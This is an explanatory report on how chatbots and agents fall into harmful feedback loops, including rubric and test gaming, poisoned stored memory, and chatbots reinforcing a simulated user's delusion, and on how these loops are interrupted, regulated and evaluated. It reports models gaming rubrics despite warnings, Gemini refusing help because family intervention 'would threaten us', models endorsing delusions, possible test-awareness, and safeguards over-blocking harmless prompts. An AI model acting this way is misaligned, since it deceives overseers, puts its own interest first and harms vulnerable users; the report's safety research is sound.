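In the writing tests, Gallego added a note to the rubric saying that responses using an irrelevant word would get a perfect score. On average, five models included the word in 59% of their first responses. A direct instruction not to game the rubric lowered this to about 42%, and the full procedure lowered it to 3.2%. Quality ratings by another model, which used the rubric without the note, stayed level or rose. In tests with two coding agents, a similar note influenced 69% of first results and none of the later ones. Each agent had only eight tasks, so the true rate for later results could still be as high as about 17%.

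These results probably overstate how well models recognise a flaw. In the writing prompt, Gallego told the models to maximise their score under the rubric, so they were following instructions when they used the word. The added note was also marked as internal and not for release, and Gallego then asked for a version of the rubric to use with other models. A model could have left the note out because it was confidential, without noticing that it was a loophole. The experiment also has no comparison in which models write the new rubric without the first response and the explanation, so it does not show whether those steps contribute anything.

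Real flaws are usually less obvious than an added note. For example, a rubric that rewards vivid detail may lead an author to invent details, and a model might find nothing in the rubric to remove. Gallego acknowledges that subtler flaws may be harder to detect this way. The experiment also tested single responses to a bad rubric, so it doesn't show that a corrected rubric prevents divergence over many attempts.

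If an agent revises the rubric for its own work, a person should compare the old and new versions before the agent uses the new one. Otherwise the agent could make its task easier by dropping a requirement it found hard to meet. The comparison takes little time because one corrected rubric can serve many tasks of the same kind.

Warning a model against gaming a task works less well than correcting the task's specification, and some warnings have no effect. In METR results that Rogero reproduces, a model gamed a task 80% of the time with the original prompt, and just as often when told not to cheat. The rate was 70% when the prompt asked it not to reward hack, but 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended.

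### Choosing which past attempts to store

When an agent learns from stored experience, filtering what it saves can stop an error before it spreads. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* tested selective addition, which saves only some attempts, combined with deletion of old records. Across three agents with different tasks, this combination performed on average 10 percentage points better than simpler policies. It also helped when the tasks changed over time or storage was limited. These results are about task success, and the effect on harmful behaviour could be different.

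The difference matters because a filter needs a way to distinguish good attempts from bad ones. If it saves the highest-rated attempts, it will save the unreasonable refund that earned a high rating, which is the record that caused the problem. The filter should use a criterion that the agent's score doesn't already include. For refunds, that could be whether the customer qualified under the company's policy.

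Frequently retrieved records deserve a second check because they influence the most decisions. Deleting a harmful record may not be enough, because later records may repeat its strategy in different words. If the operator logs which stored records were in the context when the agent produced each new one, they can trace the descendants of a harmful record and remove them too.

Developers who can retrain the model can also add examples with wrong tests to its training, as Chen and colleagues did with a Qwen3 model. Over eight revisions with misleading feedback, its success rate rose from 47.7% to 50.5%, while that of a version trained without those examples fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. On a separate set of problems with correct tests, the retrained model did slightly worse, at 37.4% compared with 38.0%. Chen and colleagues think it had become less likely to accept feedback, even when the feedback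 was correct.

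## Interrupting a conversation that is already going wrong

If a chatbot has spent three weeks helping someone build a false belief, the belief remains after the session ends. The operator can't undo it by going back to an earlier draft, as they could if an agent had started gaming its score. An interruption therefore has to stop the chatbot from adding to the belief and leave the user willing to hear another view. Nearly all the evidence is about the first of these requirements.

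### Correcting course in the next reply

The mildest option is to let the conversation continue and change what the chatbot writes. The user then gets an objection instead of a confirmation, and the objection stays in the context for later replies. In simulations by Weilnhammer and colleagues, replacing one bad reply with a safer one made the replies after it slightly safer.

Nicholls and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 repeatedly corrected Lee, the acted user who believed that reality was a simulation, in a similar way. Claude usually opened with a phrase like "Lee, I need to pause here". It then treated his latest experience as a symptom, dropped the name Anima, denied being conscious, and admitted that it had helped build the story. Finally, it pointed him to other people and assured him that it wasn't abandoning him.

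GPT-5.2 Instant also wrote that it should have redirected Lee much more firmly earlier. It sometimes used his own words as evidence. For example, Lee had written that the chatbot was the only part of reality he was still certain of, and GPT-5.2 Instant cited this unprompted as a sign that he relied on it too much.

A model can refuse a request without correcting the course of the conversation. Lee asked for a letter explaining the simulation to his family, and both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 refused to write it. Gemini's reason was that his family would think he was having a breakdown and might intervene, which "would threaten us". GPT-5.2 offered a different letter, telling his family that his thoughts had been frightening and that he couldn't carry this alone any more. A test that only counted refusals would score the two replies equally, even though only GPT-5.2's encouraged Lee to turn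 to the people best placed to help him.

Nicholls and colleagues think each part of a good correction depends on the one before it. The model must first detect that the user may be at risk. It can then offer other explanations and help calm the user. A referral is likely to work only after that, because someone absorbed in a delusion has little reason to seek help. This order is plausible, but it is based on the models' replies rather than on observations of how users respond.

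Even the better models sometimes made mistakes. When Lee described his plan to gather followers, Claude, with the full history in its context, told him that the awakening and the ledger were real, and only then warned that the plan could hurt people. In another reply, it called itself Anima again while directing him to outside help. Like Gemini's advice about the mood stabilisers, these replies left the delusion intact. That is risky because people with delusions often reason quite well from a false premise, a point Nicholls and colleagues take from the psychologist Brendan Maher.

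### Whether a correction feels like betrayal

After weeks of agreement from Anima, Lee might be relieved when the same chat tells him that he may be ill. He might also conclude that somebody has silenced Anima, which would fit the simulation theory. Nicholls and colleagues had no users in their study, so they can't tell which reaction is more common or how many people follow a referral.

A core principle in treating delusions is to engage with the person's perspective and acknowledge their distress without confirming the belief, according to work by Turkington and colleagues that the study cites. GPT-5.2 did something like this when it told Lee that what he described was real as an experience. Psychotherapy research also finds that the quality of the therapist-patient relationship is among the most robust predictors of a good outcome. Nicholls and colleagues infer that a chatbot's existing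 relationship with a user could help the user accept a correction, and that an abrupt refusal could send the user to a more permissive system.

The inference is weaker than the research behind it, because therapists don't usually earn a patient's trust by agreeing with the delusion for three weeks. A bond formed that way may not survive the first disagreement.

How the chatbot explains its earlier replies probably matters too. Claude acknowledged its own part in the story, and admitting the mistake has the advantage of matching the transcript. GPT-5.2 sometimes described the earlier exchange as metaphor or philosophical exploration, which might calm things down but could also feel like gaslighting, because Lee can scroll up and see that nobody was treating it as a metaphor.

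It is also unclear how warm the correction should be. Claude's replies with the full history received the highest warmth ratings in the study (2.80 out of 3), while GPT-5.2's were kind but formal and relied on bullet points. Warmth may help a user accept a challenge, but it may equally strengthen the attachment that made the conversation hard to leave.

### Starting again with less history

Starting a new session removes the chatbot's earlier endorsements, which restores some models' initial judgement. With no conversation history, Gemini told Lee that the sensations he got when he thought about stopping his medication, such as tuning in to a "signal", were often warning signs of a coming crisis. It scored an average of 1.75 out of 3 for challenging the delusion in an empty session, and 0.25 after 50 turns.

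The replay test showed that, for the safer models, a new session also removes warning signs. When Lee suggested in an empty session that he and the chatbot were the only real minds, Claude gave a hedged answer about whether it had an inner life. After 50 turns, its answer stated plainly that it was reflecting his own framework back to him and that this was not depth. In an empty session, GPT-5.2 responded to an incoherent message by offering to let Lee's categories "slip a little more".

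A reset also can't fix poor judgement that a model shows from the start of a conversation. In an empty session, GPT-4o suggested that Lee consult a paranormal investigator about the being in his mirror, and Grok 4.1 Fast gave him step-by-step instructions for cutting off his family.

Dropping only the oldest turns, the simplest way to shorten a history, may remove the wrong part. An operator who dropped the first 50 turns of Lee's conversation would lose the philosophical speculation and odd perceptions that started the belief. The last 66 turns, which would remain, contain the most extreme material, including Anima, the claims of consciousness and the shared log.

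It might work better to separate the two things a history contains. The user's messages hold most of the evidence about the user, while the chatbot's replies hold the endorsements that a model tends to continue. An operator could keep the first and drop the second, or replace both with a short handover note:

The user believes reality is a simulation, and the chatbot's earlier replies supported this belief. He has considered stopping his medication and says the chatbot is the only thing he is certain of.

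Nicholls and colleagues didn't test such a note, so we don't know whether it helps, but a replay test could check this for a particular model in an afternoon. The user also needs to know about the change. If Lee writes "as you told me yesterday" and the model has no record of yesterday, it may deny something he remembers correctly.

### Asking a second model for a review

A second model can check each reply before the user receives it. If that model can't see the conversation history, the story in it can't influence the model's judgment. This worked in the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, where a separate judge without the history gave essays similar marks to those people gave. But that judge needed only the essay, while judging a chatbot's reply often requires the earlier messages. In one of the test messages, Lee called his body a chrysalis that had to dissolve and asked what was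 on the other side. GPT-4o's answer included the phrase "the threshold of a new beginning". A reviewer that saw only that phrase could mistake it for encouragement about a new job.

So the reviewer probably needs the history, but as a document to assess rather than its own conversation to continue. Gemini assessed the Lee conversation frankly once the researchers asked it to, which hints that this helps, although learning that Lee was fictional might have made frankness easier. GPT-4o defended the same conversation, which suggests that a second copy of the same model isn't always a useful reviewer.

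Moore and colleagues similarly suggest that developers add filters to flag potentially harmful uses, but acknowledge that privacy concerns could be an obstacle, according to Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026). Most of a filter's alarms will also be false, because delusional spirals are rare. False alarms matter less if they only make the system draft another reply, since a user who was never at risk would hardly notice.

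### Handing the conversation to a different model

The Lee experiment also tests switching models partway through a conversation, because a different chatbot had written the history, although Nicholls and colleagues didn't design it for that purpose. Claude and GPT-5.2 broke with the story when they took over, while the other three models continued it. This is some evidence that moving a troubled conversation to a safer model improves the next reply, provided that the provider chooses the model by testing and gives it the conversation history.

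In the Lee test, the two safer models wrote replies that tried to slow a spiralling conversation and direct an unstable person towards help. Moore's claim to Stanford HAI that chatbots have no way to do either is therefore too broad, though it fits the logs he studied, where GPT-4o was the main model.

The user may not accept the replacement. When GPT-5 came out, people complained that it was cold and rigid, and OpenAI made later versions somewhat warmer. After the company retired GPT-4o in 2026, press coverage cited by Nicholls and colleagues described users as angry and grieving. Someone who misses the old model's tone can look for it elsewhere, and the researchers warn that people who want validation may drift towards whichever model still provides it. Nobody knows how often that happens, and no single company could find out from its own logs.

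### Limiting drift inside the model

Developers can also change the model's internal computation while it generates a reply. The model turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, which depend on the context as well as the weights. Changing the activations alters the reply without changing the weights.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a model's usual character as a helpful assistant. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 240 questions as themselves and in 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it measures how much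 the model is behaving like its usual self.

To check that the direction does what its name suggests, they pushed the models along it. A small push away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on another identity, and Qwen invented a birthplace and years of work experience. A larger push made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose, a style also found in delusional chat logs.

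The team then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual position when they helped with code or writing. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, and this happened with each of the three other models that played the user. Replies far from the assistant end tended to follow messages that pressed the model to reflect on its own nature or that disclosed emotional distress. Checklists, technical questions and practical how-tos kept the model near that end.

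The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that a reply's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on the model's earlier position. If so, changing the subject could quickly return a model to its normal range. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of insider information, and a series of ordinary explanatory questions brought it back to that range. It had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests, but after these questions it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the attempts.

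That conclusion goes a little further than the analysis supports. The equation had no term for the model's own earlier position, and a message from late in a therapy-like conversation already reflects much of the earlier conversation. In the real logs that Mehta and colleagues studied, the chatbot's own earlier messages were the strongest influence on its later ones.

To hold a model in place, Lu and colleagues put a floor under its position, a method they call activation capping:

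h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the rule adds 3v and raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and h stays the same.

They tried this on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 prompts that used a role to draw out harmful answers. The best settings cut harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, such prompts had succeeded 65 to 89% of the time across the three models, so after a cut of that size roughly 26 to 35% would still succeed. The team chose the settings using these same tests, so the gain might be smaller on new prompts.

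The evidence on delusions comes from a single conversation, in which a user became convinced that Qwen was waking up and mentioned that relatives were worried. Without capping, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, it hedged about AI consciousness and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. Capping also improved the replies in two conversations with isolated and suicidal users. But the researchers replayed the same user messages each time, so the better replies couldn't change what the user wrote next. The cap was also on from the first message. This is evidence that capping can keep a conversation from going wrong. Testing whether it can correct one that has already gone wrong would require turning the cap on after harmful replies were already in the context.

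Capping requires access to the model's internals, so only the developer or someone running an open model can use it. None of the three models was a frontier model or used extended reasoning. A cap that keeps Qwen from encouraging a delusion might also make its fiction duller, because requests for a distinctive authorial voice were among the messages that caused drift. None of the four benchmarks tested fiction, so they could have missed this effect.

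A developer could instead use the position only as a warning signal and send the conversation for review when it falls. But position is a rough guide to harm, because the angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

### Breaks, time limits and ending the chat

A break reminder can affect the loop only through the user, who may sleep, eat or talk to somebody. This could help a good deal, since lost sleep and isolation both appear among the vulnerabilities in published cases. But the reminder doesn't change the model, the reply or the conversation history, so if the user returns eight hours later, the next reply continues from the same text.

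Timed reminders can also come late. China's rules require one every two hours, and California's require one every three hours for minors. At one message a minute, Lee's 116-turn conversation would end just before the Chinese reminder and more than an hour before the Californian one. A reminder triggered by the number of messages, or by their content, would arrive sooner.

A common reminder is that the user is talking to an AI, but Lee already knew that. Nicholls and colleagues observe that the AI itself is often the object of the delusion, and reminding a person that it is a machine won't do much to challenge their belief that the machine has become conscious. Suggesting that the user show the conversation to a friend would at least bring in someone from outside it.

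A time limit or a forced ending stops the exchange until the user opens another window or product. The person may still hold the beliefs but lose the companion that helped build them, which Nicholls and colleagues think some users would experience as abandonment. In a suicidal crisis, closing the window could cut off the only conversation the person is having. The case for ending a chat is much stronger when somebody else is ready to take over.

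### Bringing in another person

A chatbot that asks someone to call a friend can't ensure that the call helps. Nicholls and colleagues point out that clinicians who learn of a serious threat to life have a duty to act, and that AI providers have no equivalent duty. They propose that models flag severe and immediate danger for human review, under strict privacy thresholds, with emergency referral where necessary.

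By their account, OpenAI has voluntarily adopted a notification system for threats to other people, but the system covers self-harm only for underage users. Other companies disclose even less about their practices. Stanford HAI reports that Moore and colleagues want lawmakers to set clear rules for escalation when a user shows tendencies towards self-harm or violence.

Contacting a relative can backfire if the relative is part of the delusion. A user who thinks his sister is spying on him may become more suspicious if he learns that the chatbot company has phoned her. It would help if users chose a contact in advance, while they were well.

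Developers have mostly published evaluations of their models' replies, which can't show what happened to the people who received them. Anthropic measured encouragement of delusions separately in its report on Claude Opus 4.5 and claimed a marked improvement over the previous generation. OpenAI reported that its updates to GPT-5 handled mental health and emotional reliance better. Google's safety report for Gemini 3 Pro focused on catastrophic risks instead. These documents date from late 2025.

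### What the laws require

California's SB 243, as enacted, requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to crisis services, and to publish their protocol for doing so (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). China's *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* regulate the conversation itself more closely. Five agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins, and they came into force on 15 July, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The Chinese column below follows the full Japanese translation by the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

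| Step | California | China |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | At least every three hours, for users the operator knows are minors | For every two hours of continuous use, at any age |
| Notice that the user is talking to an AI | For known minors, and wherever a reasonable person could be misled | For everyone, with prominent reminders if a user shows signs of overdependence |
| Response to a crisis | Referral to crisis services | Calming replies and encouragement to seek help; in extreme cases, intervention and a call to a guardian or emergency contact |

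The Californian break reminder doesn't apply to an adult like Lee. The referral duty might not either, if he describes suicide only as a butterfly leaving its chrysalis. The notice for adults depends on whether someone could mistake the chatbot for a human, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the law, and Lee never mistook it for one.

The Chinese measures address the mechanism of a feedback loop more directly. Just Security highlights the ban on "excessively catering to users" in ways that induce emotional dependence or damage their real relationships. Providers also may not make dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. Users can copy their chat history and delete it to start over, though anyone who suspects a harmful loop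 should save a copy first.

These rules cover crises involving serious financial loss as well as danger to life, so they could apply to a user who is spending his savings on a delusional invention. Fines for serious violations range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and can reach 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. The power to order a provider to stop offering the service is probably a stronger threat than the fines.

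The measures' scope is less clear. They apply to services that provide continuing emotional interaction while imitating a human personality, and exclude work assistants, question answering and education without such interaction. Lee's conversation, which began with philosophy in a general-purpose chatbot, might therefore fall outside them. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the definitions and propose a general description with a list of examples. They also object that the measures use a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups, and want mental condition to count as well. That would make the rules more likely to cover people in a delusional spiral, but providers would have to judge users' mental health from chat messages, which would cause false alarms.

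New York also has a law on companion chatbots. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares the New York and California laws with an earlier draft of the Chinese measures. On this reading, the American laws let users decide what kind of relationship they want with a chatbot and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm, while the Chinese approach treats the user as vulnerable within the relationship and regulates how that relationship is designed. A delusional spiral can run for months before it reaches the extremes that the American laws address.

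It will take time to learn whether these rules work. By early October 2026 the Chinese measures had applied for less than three months. Providers with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users must assess their safety, including how they detect and handle extreme states, but the reports go to regulators and the measures don't require providers to publish them. In California, annual reporting to the Office of Suicide Prevention starts on 1 July 2027, according to Bass, Berry & Sims. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the reports will include the number of crisis referrals and no personal information about users. A rise in that number could mean more crises, better detection or more false alarms, and it won't show whether users contacted the services they were referred to.

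## Checking that an intervention worked and what it cost

Scoring only a chatbot's first answer can miss cases where it gives the right advice and later withdraws it. *SIM-UT* (2026), a test of medical triage chatbots, describes an exchange in which the chatbot correctly treated a symptom as an emergency, then withdrew its advice after the simulated user played the symptom down without adding any medical information.

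An intervention on a feedback loop can fail in the same way, because one better reply doesn't stop the loop if the user later repeats the same belief and the chatbot agrees with it. Stronger evidence would be that harmful replies no longer become more common as a conversation continues, that they don't return in later sessions, and that the user's belief or conduct has changed outside the chat. A tester can work towards that evidence in five steps.

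1. Write down the main outcome, and how much it must improve, before looking at any results.
2. Rerun the same conversation histories with and without the change.
3. Run live conversations of many turns, in which the user can respond.
4. Release the change to a random share of users and compare them with the rest.
5. Keep measuring after the full release.

The early steps are cheap and put no users at risk, so a change that fails there should go no further.

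### Fixing the outcome in advance

Suppose a chatbot's replies start at 2 on a 10-point risk scale and rise by 0.3 a turn, reaching 8 after 20 turns. If an intervention lowers the starting score to 1 but doesn't change the rate of increase, the replies still reach 7. If it halves the rate instead, they reach only 5, even though the first reply is no better than before. The rate of increase is therefore a better measure of the loop than the first score. It still needs to be considered alongside the scores themselves, because a chatbot that starts near the top of the scale has little room to get worse.

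An average over the whole conversation can hide differences in timing. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found that ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred users to outside help about equally often over 20 turns in the ordinary chat interface. But the timing differed, with ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaking at turn 4.

Choosing the outcome after seeing the results makes it easy to find an improvement by luck. Weilnhammer and colleagues scored 13 kinds of mental-health risk. If a useless change were tested on 13 independent scores at the 5% level, at least one would show a significant difference about 49% of the time (1 − 0.95¹³). Their scores overlap heavily, so the real chance would be lower, but still well above 5%. Choosing one main outcome before the test avoids this problem, and the other scores can show where to look next.

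### Rerunning the same histories

The comparison must be a new reply from the unchanged system, because replaying a conversation can produce a different result even without an intervention. *DelusionEval* replays 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm. In the original chats, 86.2% of the replies tested for delusional behaviours showed them. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but when the researchers gave it the same histories, 50.3% of its new replies showed these behaviours.

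The replay showed a 36-point improvement over the logged replies, though nobody had fixed anything. The researchers had picked those passages because the replies were bad, so second attempts would tend to look better. The original product may also have used hidden instructions or memory that the replay lacked. An operator who compared replies produced with a new safeguard to the logged ones could credit the safeguard with an improvement that would have appeared without it.

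The histories also need to be long enough, because a safeguard that passes on short extracts could still fail in the longer conversations that matter most. The main test used up to 20 messages. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversations, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

### Running live conversations

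In a live test, the simulated user should sometimes resist the intervention. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) simulates teenagers who adapt to each reply over up to 20 exchanges. When the chatbot sets a limit, the teenager accepts it in some versions of the scenario and pushes back in others. To choose the model that plays the teenager, the researchers had clinicians compare candidates for realism without knowing which model was which.

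The test should also include people who are distressed but not deluded. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) simulated matched 16-turn conversations, one with distress alone and one with the same distress as part of a delusion. Without intervention, three of the six models confirmed delusional content in 53 to 61% of their turns in the delusional version, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 5%.

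The researchers then had the models assess the user's distress before replying. This made replies safer in the ordinary conversations, but the benefit disappeared when the distress came with a delusion, which a test on ordinary distress alone would have missed. Checking for a delusion and writing guidance for the reply worked better. But the models still directed deluded users to help less often than other distressed users, and the check for delusions was unreliable on the models that most needed it.

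At least some live tests should use the product itself. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants copy messages into ChatGPT by hand and compared the results with those from the API. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, while ChatGPT-5 was somewhat worse in the chat interface. Because the difference went in opposite directions for the two models, no fixed correction can turn an API score into a product score. SIM-UT avoids this problem by sending its simulated users to the same kind of WhatsApp number that a patient would use.

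### How many cases a test needs

The following figures are example calculations, not study results, and assume a perfect detector. They use OpenAI's 0.07% as the rate, but the rate of harmful feedback loops could be quite different.

If a tester sees no harmful event in n independent cases, the true rate could still be above zero. To rule out a rate above 0.07% with 95% confidence, n must satisfy

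(1 − 0.0007)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This gives about 4,300 cases, which have to be independent. Repeated messages from the same person are not independent, so the 589 histories in DelusionEval contain less information than histories from 589 different people would.

Showing that a change halved the rate takes many more. Write p₁ for the old rate, 0.07%, and p₂ for the new one, 0.035%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs

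n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

or about 67,000 users. On average the trial would find about 47 cases in one group and 23 in the other.

A real detector makes this much harder. The one in the earlier screening example, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, would flag about 1.06% of one group and 1.03% of the other, so the trial would need about 1.7 million users in each group.

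A test can be smaller when the problem is more common. If 5% of a group were affected, detecting a halving would take about 900 people in each half of the trial. In a replay test where the old system failed on 40% of histories, about 80 independent histories per version could detect a fall to 20%. A small developer can therefore learn a lot from replay tests but probably can't measure rare harm among all its users.

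### Releasing the change to a random share of users

The operator should assign each person, rather than each conversation, to one version and keep them there. Otherwise someone could hear an objection on Monday and a confirmation on Tuesday, and memory could carry material from one version into the other.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) shows how to look beyond a chatbot's replies and measure its effect on people's decisions. Each participant made decisions under three conditions, in random order: after no chat, after a chat with an ordinary chatbot, and after a chat with one that was also instructed to help them feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward. This design suits short, separate tasks, but in a study of a growing belief, the effect of one chatbot would carry over to the next condition.

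Researchers can also measure beliefs directly. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gave people a quiz before and after they used a chatbot, with a confidence rating for each statement. The less sycophantic chatbot moved more wrong beliefs to neutral or correct. In one of the two preregistered experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, and sycophancy affected both how they judged the conflict and what they intended to do about it.

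Someone who says they intend to apologise to their sister may not do it. Researchers testing a feedback loop could therefore follow up some weeks later and ask whether the person made the call, spent the money or stopped the medication. They should also ask how sure the person now is of the belief, in a setting where the chatbot can't supply the answer.

Measuring whether users notice a safeguard is a poor substitute for measuring these outcomes. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, some users who knew about sycophancy still spiralled, so a high score on a survey item such as "I understand that this chatbot may flatter me" doesn't show that a warning worked.

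### How well model judges agree with clinicians

Few teams can pay clinicians to read thousands of conversations, so another model usually scores them. Several studies have compared model judges with human raters. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli et al., 2026), clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations with users at various levels of suicide risk. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes et al., 2026) used 64 single replies to people describing delusions or hallucinations. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) compared three psychiatrists' ratings of 360 mental-health replies but did not include a model judge.

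| Study | Agreement between people | Agreement of model judges with people |
|---|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| Aquilina and colleagues, safety scores | 0.77 to 0.88 | 0.72 to 0.82 |
| Reese and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.56 to 0.75 |
| *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* | 0.09 to 0.30 | Not tested |

A score of 1 is perfect agreement in every study, but the studies used different statistics, so small differences between rows mean little. Only Bentley's team and the psychiatrists' study relied entirely on experienced clinicians. Reese's raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training.

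The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Each had a coherent clinical approach, so a larger panel wouldn't resolve the disagreement. The written criteria conflict too. Reese and colleagues count challenging a delusion as a fault because it may make the person look for more justification, while Nicholls and colleagues count it as a sign of safety. A chatbot that starts to challenge delusions more often would score better on the Nicholls scale and worse on the Reese scale, so a tester has to choose a standard before choosing a judge.

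High overall agreement can also hide serious failures. In Bentley's study, the judges caught only 77 to 85% of what clinicians rated highly harmful. When Reese and colleagues combined three judges by majority vote, agreement was 0.97 on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished the delusion, which is the behaviour most likely to feed a loop.

If the judge misses more harmful replies after a change, the change can appear to work when it hasn't. Suppose 20% of replies are harmful both before and after the change. The judge catches 80% of the harmful replies before it, so the measured rate is 16%. If the change removes only the obvious wording and the judge then catches half, the measured rate falls to 10%. To detect this, clinicians should read a random sample of replies from both versions, including replies that the judge passed.

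Some judges err in the other direction. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), a Llama judge called for a crisis resource in 55 of 65 replies that already contained one. When asked only whether a recognised resource was present, the same model found one in 54 of those 55. Narrow factual questions may therefore help, although the fact-based method raised more false crisis alarms than the judge (48.1% against 28.4%). The judge also gave identical answers in three repeated runs, so consistency does not guarantee accuracy.

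### When the judge shares the fault

A judge from the same family as the chatbot may overlook the same problems or prefer the same style. *PatientAct* (2026), an evaluation of simulated therapy clients, raises this concern about its GPT-5.4 judge, which ranked the systems differently from human raters. Bentley and colleagues recommend against having a model family judge itself and suggest pooling several judges. Aquilina and colleagues used a Qwen judge to evaluate chatbots that included a Qwen model. They reached the same main conclusions when they repeated the analysis with another judge.

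Agreement between judge models is only limited evidence that their scores are right. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, two judge models from different companies gave very similar scores to whole conversations, with a correlation of 0.91. The judge agreed much less closely with clinicians, although that comparison used single turns. The two models may therefore agree on scores that clinicians would dispute.

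Model judges are often too lenient. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found that their ratings broadly followed human ratings but were higher. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which introduced the test that Bentley and colleagues later checked, described an early judge that also rated chatbots less strictly than clinicians did. After the developers recalibrated that judge, it erred about equally toward leniency and strictness. A judge needs to be checked against human ratings again whenever its model or prompt changes.

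DelusionEval may not have checked the judge that produced its results against human labels. It reports agreement of 0.566 with human labels, but this matches the figure for the Gemini judge in the original study of those chat logs, and DelusionEval used GPT-5.1 to score the new replies. Models in the GPT-5.4 family, which come from the same company as the judge, and a small Qwen model had the lowest rates of delusional behaviour, so it would be worth checking the scores with a judge from another company.

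### Success that doesn't last

A chatbot may behave well because something in the prompt resembles a test. The DelusionEval team replaced real names with invented full names, some with professional titles. These look odd in a casual chat, and the team acknowledges that they could reveal the evaluation. A tester can rerun some histories with more natural names to see whether the replies get worse. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no chatbot that identified their conversations as an audit, but a model could respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

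Memory can undo a reset after the test has ended. DelusionEval and the simulations by Weilnhammer and colleagues both left memory out, so neither can detect this kind of relapse. A simple check takes several sessions:

1. Apply the intervention and end the conversation normally, so that the software can save its notes.
2. Open a new conversation the next day and ask about the belief without repeating the earlier correction.
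3. Repeat the question a week later, and again after the simulated user has brought up the old story.
4. Run the same sequence with memory off.

If the bad replies return only with memory on, the reset worked but the stored notes reversed it. If they return with memory on or off once the user retells the story, the user's account is enough to restart the loop.

The user may also take the belief to another service. Suppose 100 affected people get a stricter chatbot, 40 of them leave, and 30 of the remaining 60 still show a growing belief. The company's logs now contain 30 cases instead of 100, but if all 40 who left continued elsewhere, 70 people are still affected. The analysis should therefore keep everyone in the group they started in, and a follow-up survey should try to reach those who left. If it can't reach them, the report should give a range from 30 to 70.

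A real improvement can disappear when the provider changes the model, sometimes without renaming it, as in the reversal that Kirgis and colleagues recorded. An operator should rerun a fixed set of histories about once a week and after every known update. The operator should keep part of the set private, because developers can tune a model to a public test, and should add new cases as the topics people discuss change.

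### Measuring the costs

A chatbot that refused every request would score very well on most measures of harm. Evaluators therefore also need to measure how the intervention affected conversations that were fine before.

Bensal and colleagues checked that their remedies preserved factual recall, but memory also helps models correct their mistakes. When a simulated user had stated a correct belief, the stored notes led models to correct 72 to 87% of their initial mistakes on moral questions and 38 to 43% on science questions. Turning memory off stops false beliefs from returning, but it also removes these corrections.

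Safeguards can also block harmless requests. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* revised its rules after clinicians reviewed them, and also reworded the prompt that extracts facts from each conversation. The share of prompts blocked on a benchmark for excessive refusals then rose from 6.0% to 16.0%. The new rules accounted for a net 6 of the 50 extra blocks, and the reworded prompt for the rest. Many came from model outputs that didn't fit the expected format, which the software blocked as a precaution. Looking at individual blocks can therefore reveal causes that are much easier to fix than the policy itself.

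These side effects are far easier to detect than a drop in rare harm. By the same formula as before, detecting a rise from 6% to 16% takes only about 150 prompts per version. The prompts should include an excited message about a new business, a calm description of a religious experience, and a novel with a deluded narrator.

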